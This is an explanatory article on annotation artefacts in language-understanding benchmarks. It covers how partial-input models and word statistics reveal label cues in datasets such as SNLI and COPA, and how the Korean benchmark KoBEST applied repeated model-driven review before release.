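# Removing annotation artefacts from language-understanding benchmarks through repeated model-driven review

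## Annotation artefacts and the tasks in which they arise

Model-driven review is a procedure for cleaning a language-understanding benchmark before its release. A benchmark is a collection of test items with known answers, called labels, and a model's score is usually the share of items it answers correctly. People who write these items tend to leave patterns in them, called annotation artefacts, such as a word that appears mostly in items with one label. A model that has learned such a pattern can score well without the reasoning the items are meant to require. In model-driven review, the benchmark team trains an ad-hoc model (one it will later discard) on the draft data, inspects the model's predictions for words and phrases tied to one label, and has people revise the items. The team then repeats the process on the revised data, and each full pass is called a round. Kim, Jang and colleagues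 (2022) named the procedure in *KOBEST* and carried out up to three rounds for each dataset in their Korean benchmark.

### Five task formats

Much of the research on artefacts concerns natural language inference (NLI). Each item consists of two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide how the hypothesis relates to the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. These examples come from the instructions given to the writers of SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015).

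Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)* tests reasoning about cause and effect. In one item, a man has broken his toe, and the model must pick the more likely cause: he got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a format in which each item describes a short series of events and offers four possible endings. In an item from the Korean version, archers enter the stadium, shake hands with their opponents and listen to their coach. All four endings are about archery, but in three of them an archer is already aiming, shooting or hitting the target. The correct ending is therefore the fourth, in which the archers take their places and get out their bows.

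*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs yes/no questions with paragraphs that answer them. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup. Its paragraph mentions only that the team reached the finals once and lost, so the answer is no.

Finally, a word-in-context item contains two sentences that use the same word, and the model must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) give the bed of a river and the bed a person sleeps in as an example of different meanings.

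### How writers leave cues behind

About 2,500 people wrote the hypotheses of SNLI through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) describes the same procedure for MultiNLI, a later collection that draws on more kinds of text. Because every premise comes with one hypothesis of each kind, the three labels are equally common and the premise alone gives no information about the label.

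The writer of a hypothesis knew its label beforehand, so whatever they did differently for a false sentence than for a true one stays in the text. Adding "not" or "nobody" to the caption takes almost no effort compared with thinking up a scene that conflicts with it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) quotes a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, which the worker contradicted by writing that she is not taking money for them. Workers also wrote that somebody is sleeping, which contradicts nearly any activity. For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose or a reason that the caption leaves open. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some".

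Haste only partly explains these artefacts. The dog example in the SNLI instructions contains a general word ("animals") and an added purpose ("to catch a stick"), and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the writers. To study effort more directly, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, had 73 workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and logged their keystrokes and working time. Models limited to crude shortcuts, such as answering without the passage, tended to do better on questions from workers who copied from the passage or reused their own phrasing. Short working time and short questions predicted this only weakly. A worker can therefore write slowly and still leave cues by using the same formula for every question.

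The other formats differ in how much the answer can shape the wording. BoolQ's questions are Google searches by people who didn't know the answer, so the answer could not influence their phrasing, and Clark and colleagues found that models given only the question do very poorly. The Korean yes/no task is less protected because its annotators wrote questions to fit paragraphs they were shown. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados took their sentences from dictionaries, whose editors had no test label in mind. In COPA, a person has to invent both the right and the wrong alternative. In the English HellaSwag, a language model writes the wrong endings, so differences between human and machine prose could give away the answer.

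### Measuring a cue

A cue is a word, phrase or surface feature, such as length, that occurs more often with one label than with the others. Its label skew is one label's share of the items containing the cue, compared with that label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 NLI pairs, 1,000 for each label, and the word "nobody" occurs in 100 hypotheses, 80 of which are contradictions. Contradictions then make up 80% of the items with the word but 33% of the dataset. A cue can therefore be skewed even when the labels are balanced overall. In COPA and HellaSwag, a cue is a feature that is more common in right alternatives than in wrong ones, or the reverse. If a cue occurs in only a few items, its skew may be due to chance.

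*Judging by the Cover* (2026) cites earlier work that defines an artefact as a feature that predicts the label but has no bearing on the competence under test. A cue is therefore not always an artefact, and deciding whether it bears on that competence takes judgement. For example, "animal" is a cue for entailment, but as Gururangan and colleagues point out, an NLI test should cover facts such as a dog being an animal.

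Counting words misses cues that nobody thought to count. A broader check is to train a partial-input model, which receives only part of each item, such as the endings without the description. A full-input model receives the whole item. In NLI, the usual partial-input model is the hypothesis-only model, which receives the second sentence without the first. If a partial-input model scores above chance, the score expected from guessing, the part it received must contain information about the label. Chance is one in three for NLI with balanced labels, one in two for COPA and word-in-context, and one in four for HellaSwag. When labels are unequal, the score to beat is higher. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%, while random guessing would score 50%.

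Zellers and colleagues ran this check on SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, with BERT, a language model from 2018. With the full item BERT scored 86.7%, and with the endings alone 74.8%. A useful way to put such a pair of numbers is the share of above-chance performance that survives, a measure that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, apply to several kinds of damaged input:

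R = 100 × (partial score − chance) / (full score − chance)

For SWAG this is 100 × (74.8 − 25) / (86.7 − 25), or about 81, so BERT could achieve most of its above-chance accuracy from the endings alone.

Zellers and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on the endings alone, so their result shows how much information the endings contain, but not whether a model given the full input relies on it. A dataset can still contain artefacts when a hypothesis-only model scores at chance, because some cues depend on both sentences, such as the number of words they share.

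### Why a random split hides cues

Benchmark teams normally split their items into a training set for the model to learn from, a development set for comparing versions and settings, and a test set for the final score. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 pairs in each of the other two sets. The held-out test set is meant to catch overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training items that do not hold for new ones.

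Cues occur in the test items as well as the training items. Contradictions make up 80% of the occurrences of "nobody", so if the team picks a tenth of the dataset at random as its test set, the expected share there is also 80%. A model that learned in training to answer "contradiction" whenever the word appears will be right on about 80% of the new test items that contain it. The test correctly shows that the rule carries over to new items from the same source, but it doesn't show whether the rule has anything to do with inference.

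Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. The stars in their training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network easily classified new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all work on the original images, so testing on more such images cannot distinguish them. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) makes a similar criticism of language research: testing on data like the training data favours models that capture arbitrary statistical patterns well.

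Bowman and colleagues put each photo caption into only one of the three sets, so no test premise appears in training. But the same workforce wrote the hypotheses in all three sets, following the same instructions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, therefore divided datasets by writer. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, they held out five groups of five writers in turn, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. On MultiNLI and CommonsenseQA, another question set, accuracy was lower in only about half the cases. They recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

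That advice helps against personal habits, but it cannot expose a habit that all the writers share. In MultiNLI, for example, Gururangan and colleagues could predict more than half of the labels from the hypothesis alone. Yet when Geva and colleagues added some of a held-out writer's items to the training data, accuracy on that writer's remaining items barely changed.

A test set prepared differently from the training data can reveal artefacts that a random split would hide. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an example from outside language, a benchmark for diagnosing pneumonia in children. A classifier that used only properties of the image files reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992 (chance is 0.5) when trained and tested on different portions of the training pool. On the official test set it reached 0.496. Evidently, the files for the two diagnoses had been stored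 or processed differently in the training pool, and the official test files did not share that difference. Anyone who had merged the two sets and split them at random could have missed the problem.

### Validity, and three faults that threaten it

Evaluation validity, usually called construct validity in the literature, is the degree to which a benchmark score measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, defines it by how far a score supports claims about the phenomenon of interest. Nobody can measure reasoning directly, as one measures height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to check whether scores on several tests of one ability agree with each other, and agree more closely than they do with scores on tests of something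 else. Artefacts can undermine this check. If the writers of two NLI benchmarks followed the same procedure, scores on the two may agree partly because the same cues work on both.

Cues are often confused with two other faults, wrong labels and leaked test items. Two surveys, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) and *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), list all three separately. This distinction is useful because the faults have different remedies.

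A careful reader can find a wrong label by looking at the item alone. Three of the BoolQ researchers relabelled 110 of their questions and disagreed with the existing answer on eleven; five were misreadings by the annotator and six were debatable. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) mentions a similar check of MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, in which experts found both erroneous and ambiguous items. A cue, however, can be found only by looking at many items together. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts do not make any particular item incorrect, and "nobody" in one contradiction is good English. A wrong label lowers the score of a model that reads the item correctly, while a cue raises the score of a model that has not done the task.

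Leakage means that test items, or copies of them, were in the model's training data, so the model may simply reproduce an answer. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, counts duplicates across the training and test sets as one form of it. For large language models, the more common worry is that the web text they train on contains test items, and Gevers and colleagues list HellaSwag among the benchmarks found in widely used training collections. Leakage depends on the model as well as the benchmark, because one model may have trained on a test that is new to another, whereas a cue in the items is available to every model.

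High scores on an old benchmark could come from annotation artefacts or from leakage of test items into training data. To separate the two, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new NLI items with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, too late for any of the eight language models they tested to have trained on. Some items followed MultiNLI's style and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers deleted all nouns, every model kept more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. Deleting the function words that carry the cues gave the advantage to the other items. Leakage cannot explain these differences.

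Model-driven review is meant to remove cues. Reviewers may also correct wrong labels when they reread items, but rewriting items before release cannot keep a published test out of the training data of later models.

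## What audits of finished datasets found

Researchers first documented artefacts in datasets that were already published and widely used. They usually trained a model on only part of each input, compared its score with that of guessing, and searched for the words or features that explained the difference. A benchmark team can apply the same methods to its own draft, so these audits also indicate what a review before release could find or miss.

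### Cues in SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set with the same kinds of text as the training data and 52.3% on the test set with other kinds. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on each test set.

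To find the words responsible, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Here p is a share of the training data. The fraction compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. It equals the label's share of the items containing the word divided by its share of the whole dataset, so PMI measures label skew on a logarithmic scale. If contradictions make up 80% of the items containing "nobody" and a third of the dataset, the fraction is 2.4. If a word is unrelated to the label, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is zero.

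Rare words distort this ranking. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has the highest possible ratio, 3, but three occurrences are weak evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count (add-100 smoothing). The rare word's counts for the three labels become 103, 100 and 100, and its ratio falls to about 1.02. A word that occurs 2,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a ratio of about 2.7.

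The five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI were "outdoors", "least", "instrument", "outside" and "animal". Neutral hypotheses were associated with modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite", and in MultiNLI also with "because". Contradictions were associated with "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat", the last probably because so many of the photos show dogs. None of these words is very common, and even the most frequent of SNLI's top five contradiction words occurs in only 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier's score must therefore come from many small habits in how annotators write, and removing only the top few words would leave most of the problem in place.

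Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. In 8.8% of entailments, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses, so some writers apparently produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI.

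The word lists are consistent with the suspicion that the dog example in the SNLI instructions primed the workers. The example's entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors", which are both among the top five words for that label. Its contradiction has the pets "sitting on a couch", and 59% of the 8,039 occurrences of "is sitting" in the SNLI training data are in contradictions. However, workers might have thought of sitting anyway, because it contradicts most activities in a photo, and no comparison group wrote hypotheses without seeing the example.

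In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) repeated the SNLI audit with a newer model, ELECTRA-Small. The model scored 61.6% from hypotheses alone and 89.4% with both sentences, so it kept about half of its above-chance accuracy without the premise. The version of SNLI available today still contains the cues. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always in contradictions, and "is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times, 86% of them in contradictions.

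The same study shows that the choice of ranking can greatly change which cues people see first when deciding what to rewrite. A standard measure that multiplies a cue's skew by its frequency ranked "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of the phrase's occurrences are in contradictions. When Román Jaimes used the logarithm of the frequency instead, "nobody is" moved to the top, and the number of negative phrases in the list rose from one to five.

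### Easy and Hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into an Easy part, containing the items fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a Hard part, containing the rest. They trained three of the best NLI models of the time on the full training data and scored each part separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the MultiNLI test set that matches the training data.

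| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

DIIN, the best of the three, loses about 21 points between the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated their ability. A model that uses cues would be expected to show such a gap, because in Hard items the cues are absent or point to the wrong label. But Hard items may also be harder for a reader who uses no cues, partly because mislabelled and ambiguous items are likely to be among them. DIIN also scores 72.7% on Hard items, about twice what guessing would give, while fastText scores zero on them by construction,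 so DIIN must have used the premise in many of them.

The team released the Hard sets. They suggested balancing cues across labels rather than just deleting Easy items, partly because deletion can create new cues. They also proposed that future projects use a model during data collection to flag items with overused formulas, which is close to model-driven review.

### Story endings and other inference datasets

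An audit from the previous year had shown that a check before release can miss artefacts. In the story cloze task, a model reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the right one of two endings. Its makers had the same person write both endings, so that differences between authors could not reveal the answer. The nine baseline methods they tried all scored near chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a simple linear classifier on the style of the endings: their length, short sequences of characters, and word patterns with most content words replaced by their part of speech. Without seeing the story, the classifier chose correctly 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published system.

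The differences behind this result are slight. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings had fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". People evidently write differently when they have to make a story incoherent, and the nine baselines were too weak to detect these differences. Finding no artefacts with one method is therefore only limited evidence that a dataset is clean.

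Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, extended the audit to ten NLI datasets. Their hypothesis-only model beat always giving the most common label on six datasets and did no better on the other four. The largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to fit a given label. In SICK, one of the four datasets with no gain, the makers had produced the sentences by rule and people only judged them. These results fit the view that writing to a label is the main source of artefacts, though the ten datasets also differ in size, subject and number of labels, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction.

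Poliak and colleagues found a cue in the FN+ dataset that counting single words would have missed. The dataset's makers had created many false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that did not fit, as in "That is the road the system works". No frequent word was strongly skewed towards one label, but the hypothesis-only model still gained a few points by using bad grammar as a cue. In samples of its correct answers, 88% of the hypotheses labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed.

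### COPA and its balanced version

COPA has only 1,000 items, half for training and half for testing, so its cues are harder to distinguish from chance. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, looked for words that occur in only one of an item's two alternatives. A word's coverage is the share of all items in which this happens, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the alternative with the word is correct. The word "a" has a coverage of 21.2% and a productivity of 57.5%, while "the" has a productivity of 38.8%, which means the alternative containing it is more often wrong.

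These skews are weak. The figures for "a" amount to 61 right alternatives out of 106, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The stronger evidence is that RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 59.6% on the test set when trained and tested on the alternatives alone. Guessing would score about 50%, and a gap that large over 500 test items is unlikely to be luck.

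To neutralise the cues, five fluent English speakers wrote a mirrored version of every training item, keeping both alternatives but changing the premise so that the wrong one became right. In one original item, a woman hums to herself, and the more likely cause is that she was in a good mood rather than nervous. In the mirrored item, she trembles, and the more likely cause is that she was nervous. Every alternative in the resulting training set, Balanced COPA, is right once and wrong once, so no word in the alternatives can reveal the answer by itself. The mirrored items are slightly less clear than the originals. A majority vote of three workers was right on all 100 original items sampled and on 97 of 100 mirrored ones, and the workers disagreed more often on the mirrored items.

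Kavumba and colleagues left the test set unchanged but split it into 190 Easy and 310 Hard items. An item counted as Easy if RoBERTa, given only the alternatives, solved it in all three training runs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models that saw the whole item.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original COPA | 83.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT | Balanced COPA | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
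| RoBERTa | original COPA | 91.6 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa | Balanced COPA | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

BERT's advantage on Easy items disappeared after balanced training, which is good evidence that it had used the cues. Its overall score fell by only two points, so it could also learn much of the task without them. RoBERTa had a statistically significant gap of 6.3 points between Easy and Hard items, which suggests some reliance on cues, according to the paper's discussion. The paper's summary is therefore slightly too generous in stating that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on them.

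Part of the improvement on Hard items may come from the amount of training data rather than its balance, since Balanced COPA is twice as large as the original training set. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on only half of it, RoBERTa scored 85.4% on Hard items, almost the same as with the original data. BERT scored 72.8%, which was still an improvement over the original data but a smaller one than with the full Balanced COPA.

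Balancing words also does nothing about other shortcuts. Researchers later tested whether COPA models choose the alternative closest in meaning to the premise. They added the premise as a third alternative, which cannot be right because an event is not its own cause or effect. BERT's accuracy was 59.3% when the third alternative was a random sentence and 11.6% when it was the premise, a drop of almost 48 points. After training on Balanced COPA, the drop grew to 50 points for BERT, from 17 to 20 for RoBERTa, and from 15 to 25 for ALBERT. It shrank slightly only for DeBERTa, the most accurate of the four models.

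In a second test, one alternative was a cause of the premise and the other an effect, and the model had to pick whichever the question asked for. All four models did worse after balanced training, by between 0.4 points (BERT) and 9.1 points (ALBERT). Yet all four did better on the Hard items of the original test. Balancing therefore reduced reliance on the cues it targeted but, in most of the models, increased reliance on a different one. A likely reason is that every pair of alternatives appears twice in Balanced COPA, with opposite answers. The wording of the alternatives alone then can't identify the answer, so a model has to use some relation to the premise, which may be causation or mere similarity. The larger training set may also have contributed.

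### When partial input is legitimately enough

An above-chance score on partial input does not always come from an artefact. Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) made this point in *CODAH* about their dataset of 2,801 commonsense questions, each with four possible sentence endings. The question writers, mostly computer science students, earned extra credit for questions that BERT answered wrongly, including after further training on other students' questions. This was meant to discourage cues. BERT still scored 52.2% from the answers alone, compared with 67.5% when it also had the question. Chance is 25%, so BERT kept 64% of its above-chance accuracy without the question.

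Chen and colleagues accepted that artefacts such as answer length might be responsible, but they also noted that many wrong answers are absurd on their own. In one, a person picks up his phone to tell his mother that he doesn't have his phone. Rejecting that answer doesn't require the question, but it does require common sense, which the benchmark is meant to test. Poliak and colleagues found similar cases in an NLI dataset about the properties of things mentioned in a sentence. Their hypothesis-only model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected that a campaign was. The researchers regarded this as knowledge about the world, though they found items that require the premise more interesting.

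The strength of this defence depends on the task. It is weak for SNLI, because a sentence about a sleeping man is not absurd, and whether it is a contradiction depends entirely on the caption. It is also weak for Cs-Ex, a commonsense explanation dataset. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reports that RoBERTa reached up to 85.4% on Cs-Ex from the answers alone, compared with a chance level of 33.3%, and that the word most predictive of a right answer was "not", which has little to do with common sense.

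High scores on scrambled input are hard to interpret for the same reason as high scores on incomplete input. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa averaged 78% on COPA when the words within each alternative were shuffled, and treats this as evidence of superficial cues linking the alternatives to the premise. But a person who reads that a man broke his toe, and then sees the jumbled words "hammer", "dropped" and "foot", would also choose the right alternative. Deciding whether a score reflects an artefact requires examining what the model is relying on.

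### Whether full-input models use the cues

Even when a high partial-input score comes from an artefact, it proves only that a model can exploit the cue, not that a model given the whole item does so. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction. Román Jaimes overlooks it in arguing that any SNLI accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious patterns, since a full-input model could reach the same answers by comparing the two sentences.

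Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models use the premise. They chose SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For example, one hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox in a green field, contradicts it, and the new premise, in which the ox carries her through the Sahara, entails it. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises.

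RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary SNLI data, usually predicted the new label. Its accuracy averaged about 73% across 300 edited items and was 90% for contradictions that had become entailments. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore describe high partial-input scores as a warning sign, not proof, that a model relies on partial input. RoBERTa used the premise, but not always enough to override the hypothesis. It was right on only 42% of neutral items that had become entailments, and its overall 73% compares with 91% on the regular test set.

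Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* and applied it to ten datasets. Their test replaces the premise with one from a random other item. Unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. The share of answers that change measures the model's attentiveness to the premise. On RTE, an older NLI dataset, models changed at least 97% of these answers. On MultiNLI they changed between 47% and 82%, so they often gave the same answer even after the premise was replaced.

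The size of the cues only partly predicted whether full-input models used the whole input. They nearly always did when partial-input models beat the most common label by less than 10 points, but results varied when the gains were large. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, question-only models had a large advantage, yet full-input models changed more than 97% of their answers when the passage changed. A low partial-input score is therefore stronger evidence that full-input models use the whole input than a high score is that they don't.

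A low score from a partial-input model does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts. For *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber planted an artefact in SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and chose the words so that only the pair identified the label. A full-input model can get every answer from the code words, but in the most extreme version of the data no partial-input model can beat chance. The test by Elazar and colleagues can also miss an artefact. A model that only counts shared words would pass it, because random pairs of sentences share few words.

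In that study, Elazar and colleagues trained the language model T5-large twice on MultiNLI, once on the ordinary data and once with added items that had mismatched premises and were labelled neutral. With the added items, the share of answers that changed with the premise rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. Accuracy on the regular development set was 89.3% both times, so the benchmark's users could not have seen the difference from the score.

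## The model-driven review of the Korean benchmark KoBEST

SNLI and COPA were already in use when researchers audited them, so the researchers could only report cues or work around them. Kim and colleagues, based at the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom and the University of Oxford, searched for cues in KoBEST while they could still rewrite its items, and they cite the SNLI audit as one of their reasons. Their paper first appeared as a preprint in April 2022. Jang is the first author of the conference version, published that October, so some later papers cite the benchmark under Jang's name.

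### The five tasks and their writing rules

KoBEST contains about 24,000 items in Korean. Four of its tasks follow the formats of the English datasets BoolQ, COPA, WiC (word-in-context) and HellaSwag. In a fifth, KB-SentiNeg, models classify product reviews as positive or negative.

| Task | Training items | Development items | Test items | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KB-BoolQ | 3,665 | 700 | 1,404 | Wikipedia |
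| KB-COPA | 3,076 | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| KB-WiC | 3,318 | 1,260 | 1,260 | Korean dictionaries |
| KB-HellaSwag | 2,029 | 500 | 500 | Wikipedia, YouTube |
| KB-SentiNeg | 3,649 | 400 | 397 | product reviews |

Four native speakers with a university background in Korean language education or literature produced the items. Linguists at SK Telecom designed the tasks, trained the annotators and reviewed their work. Such a team should misunderstand the task less often than SNLI's 2,500 online workers, but each annotator's habits can affect more of the data. The annotators averaged about 6,000 items each, so a phrase that one of them favoured for wrong answers could recur many times in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommend dividing the data by writer, but the KoBEST paper doesn't mention doing this.

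KB-COPA has the strictest writing rules. Both alternatives must describe the same kind of thing, such as two actions or two states, and both must contain a keyword related to the premise. For the premise "The war had begun", one alternative is that soldiers returned home and the other is that soldiers were sent to battle. Since "soldiers" appears in both, a model can't use the word's association with war to pick the right one. Every sentence must also be in the past tense and have an explicit subject, although Korean speakers often leave the subject out. Kim and colleagues give clarity as the reason for these two requirements, but they also prevent writers from, for example, using the present tense more often in wrong alternatives than in right ones.

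Even in the paper's own example, a model could still find the right answer just by choosing the alternative most similar to the premise, because "battle" is closer in meaning to "war" than "home" is.

In KB-HellaSwag, all four endings must fit the topic of the context, so that only the order of events distinguishes the right one. People wrote the wrong endings, unlike in the English version. In KB-BoolQ, the paragraph alone must settle the answer. Kim and colleagues introduced this rule to exclude outside knowledge, but it also makes artefacts easier to identify. If a model that saw only the questions did well on KB-BoolQ, it would be hard to attribute its success to legitimate common sense, because common sense is not supposed to be enough to answer them.

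The answer to a KB-WiC item is True if a target word means the same in both sentences and False if it doesn't. Under the rules, annotators had to take the sentences from dictionary examples, although the paper elsewhere says they wrote everything except the KB-BoolQ paragraphs from scratch. For False items, the target had to be a homonym (one of several unrelated words that look the same, like "bat" in English), because words with several related meanings were too hard even for native speakers.

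This last rule could itself create a cue. The paper describes all the targets as homonyms, but the written rule requires homonyms only for False items. If annotators also used words with a single meaning for True items, a model could recognise those items from the target word alone.

### What the linguists found by reading

Before any model was involved, the linguists read every item and found two major problems. One was that many items in KB-COPA were near-duplicates with cause and effect swapped. For example, one item states that the weather has become colder and asks for the cause (winter has come, not summer). Another states that winter has come and asks for the effect (the weather became colder, not hotter). Kim and colleagues suspect that annotators found it easier to swap two sentences than to think of a new situation. The linguists removed or changed these items because they made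 the data less diverse. Near-duplicates are also a problem because a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

The second problem was that some contexts in KB-HellaSwag contained too little detail for anyone to work out the right ending. The videos and articles that the annotators used sometimes lacked that detail too. The linguists added clues to these contexts.

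Careful readers are well placed to find both faults, because a thin context is visible in a single item and a near-duplicate is visible to anyone who has read both versions. An ad-hoc model would help much less. It would often choose the wrong ending for a thin context, but it also gets sound items wrong when they are difficult, so you could not tell the cause from the error. Near-duplicates would raise its score without making any word noticeably skewed towards one answer. However, a linguist who reads thousands of questions one at a time is unlikely to notice that most of those with a number in them have the same answer.

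### The model-driven review step by step

The team began by training an ad-hoc model on the first draft of each task. The paper does not report which model they used or how much of each item they gave it. A weak model can miss cues, as the nine baselines did in the story cloze task. Using a stronger model may reveal more cues, but the revised items may then be unusually hard for similar models.

The meaning of a correct answer depends on how much of the item the model sees. A model that sees a whole KB-BoolQ item and correctly answers False may have used the paragraph or merely reacted to a number in the question. Showing the model only the question rules out the first explanation.

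Next, the team had the model predict the labels of the development and test items. Held-out items are the right choice because a model may have memorised the answers to its training items. But cues in the training set matter too, and the caption of the paper's flowchart describes the purpose as removing artefacts from training data. A team can get held-out predictions for all its items by dividing the data into, for example, five parts and training five models, each of which predicts the part it has not seen. Kim and colleagues do not mention doing anything like this.

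The paper also says only that the linguists updated "the datasets", without specifying whether these included the training items. If the linguists changed only the development and test items, later models would still learn the cue in training and lose points on the test. If they changed the training items too, later models would have no cue to learn.

The third step was to look for words, patterns or phrases that were strongly correlated with a label. This can be done without a model, by counting how often each word occurs with each label, but predictions help show whether a model relies on the cue. Suppose that 100 development items contain a number and that 70 of them are False. A model that predicts False 72 times may be classifying the items well, but one that predicts False 95 times is probably relying on the numbers, and it must be wrong on at least 25 of the 30 True items. Comparing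 predictions with labels would help a team decide which skewed words to deal with first. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they made such comparisons.

The paper also doesn't say how they searched, how often a phrase had to occur, or what counted as a strong correlation. One of their findings suggests that people did some of the grouping, because the category "number-related" covers many different words and digits, each of which might have been too rare to stand out in a simple word count. Having linguists look at the results helps here, since they can recognise that "three", "1950" and "twice" belong together.

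In the fourth step, the linguists analysed the problems and revised the data. To balance the imaginary 100 items, 70 of them False, they could delete 40 False items, which leaves 30 of each kind, or remove the numbers from 40 False items. They could also write 40 new True items with numbers, or rewrite 20 False items so that the right answer becomes True, which gives 50 of each.

Deleting items makes the dataset smaller, and taking numbers out of items leaves fewer that test whether a model can read numbers. Rewriting or adding items keeps the numbers but takes more work, and the new wording may contain new cues. The paper reports that the linguists both removed and modified artefacts, but it doesn't say how often they did each or whether anyone rechecked the labels afterwards.

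Finally, the team repeated the process up to three times for each dataset. A second round can catch cues that the first revision introduced and weaker cues that a stronger one had hidden. The paper doesn't report the number of rounds for each task or a rule for stopping. A team could stop when a partial-input model no longer beats chance, or when no frequent phrase's skew towards one label exceeds a fixed limit. A team that instead stopped when it ran out of time could complete the same number of rounds and have a much less clean dataset.

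### What the model-driven review found

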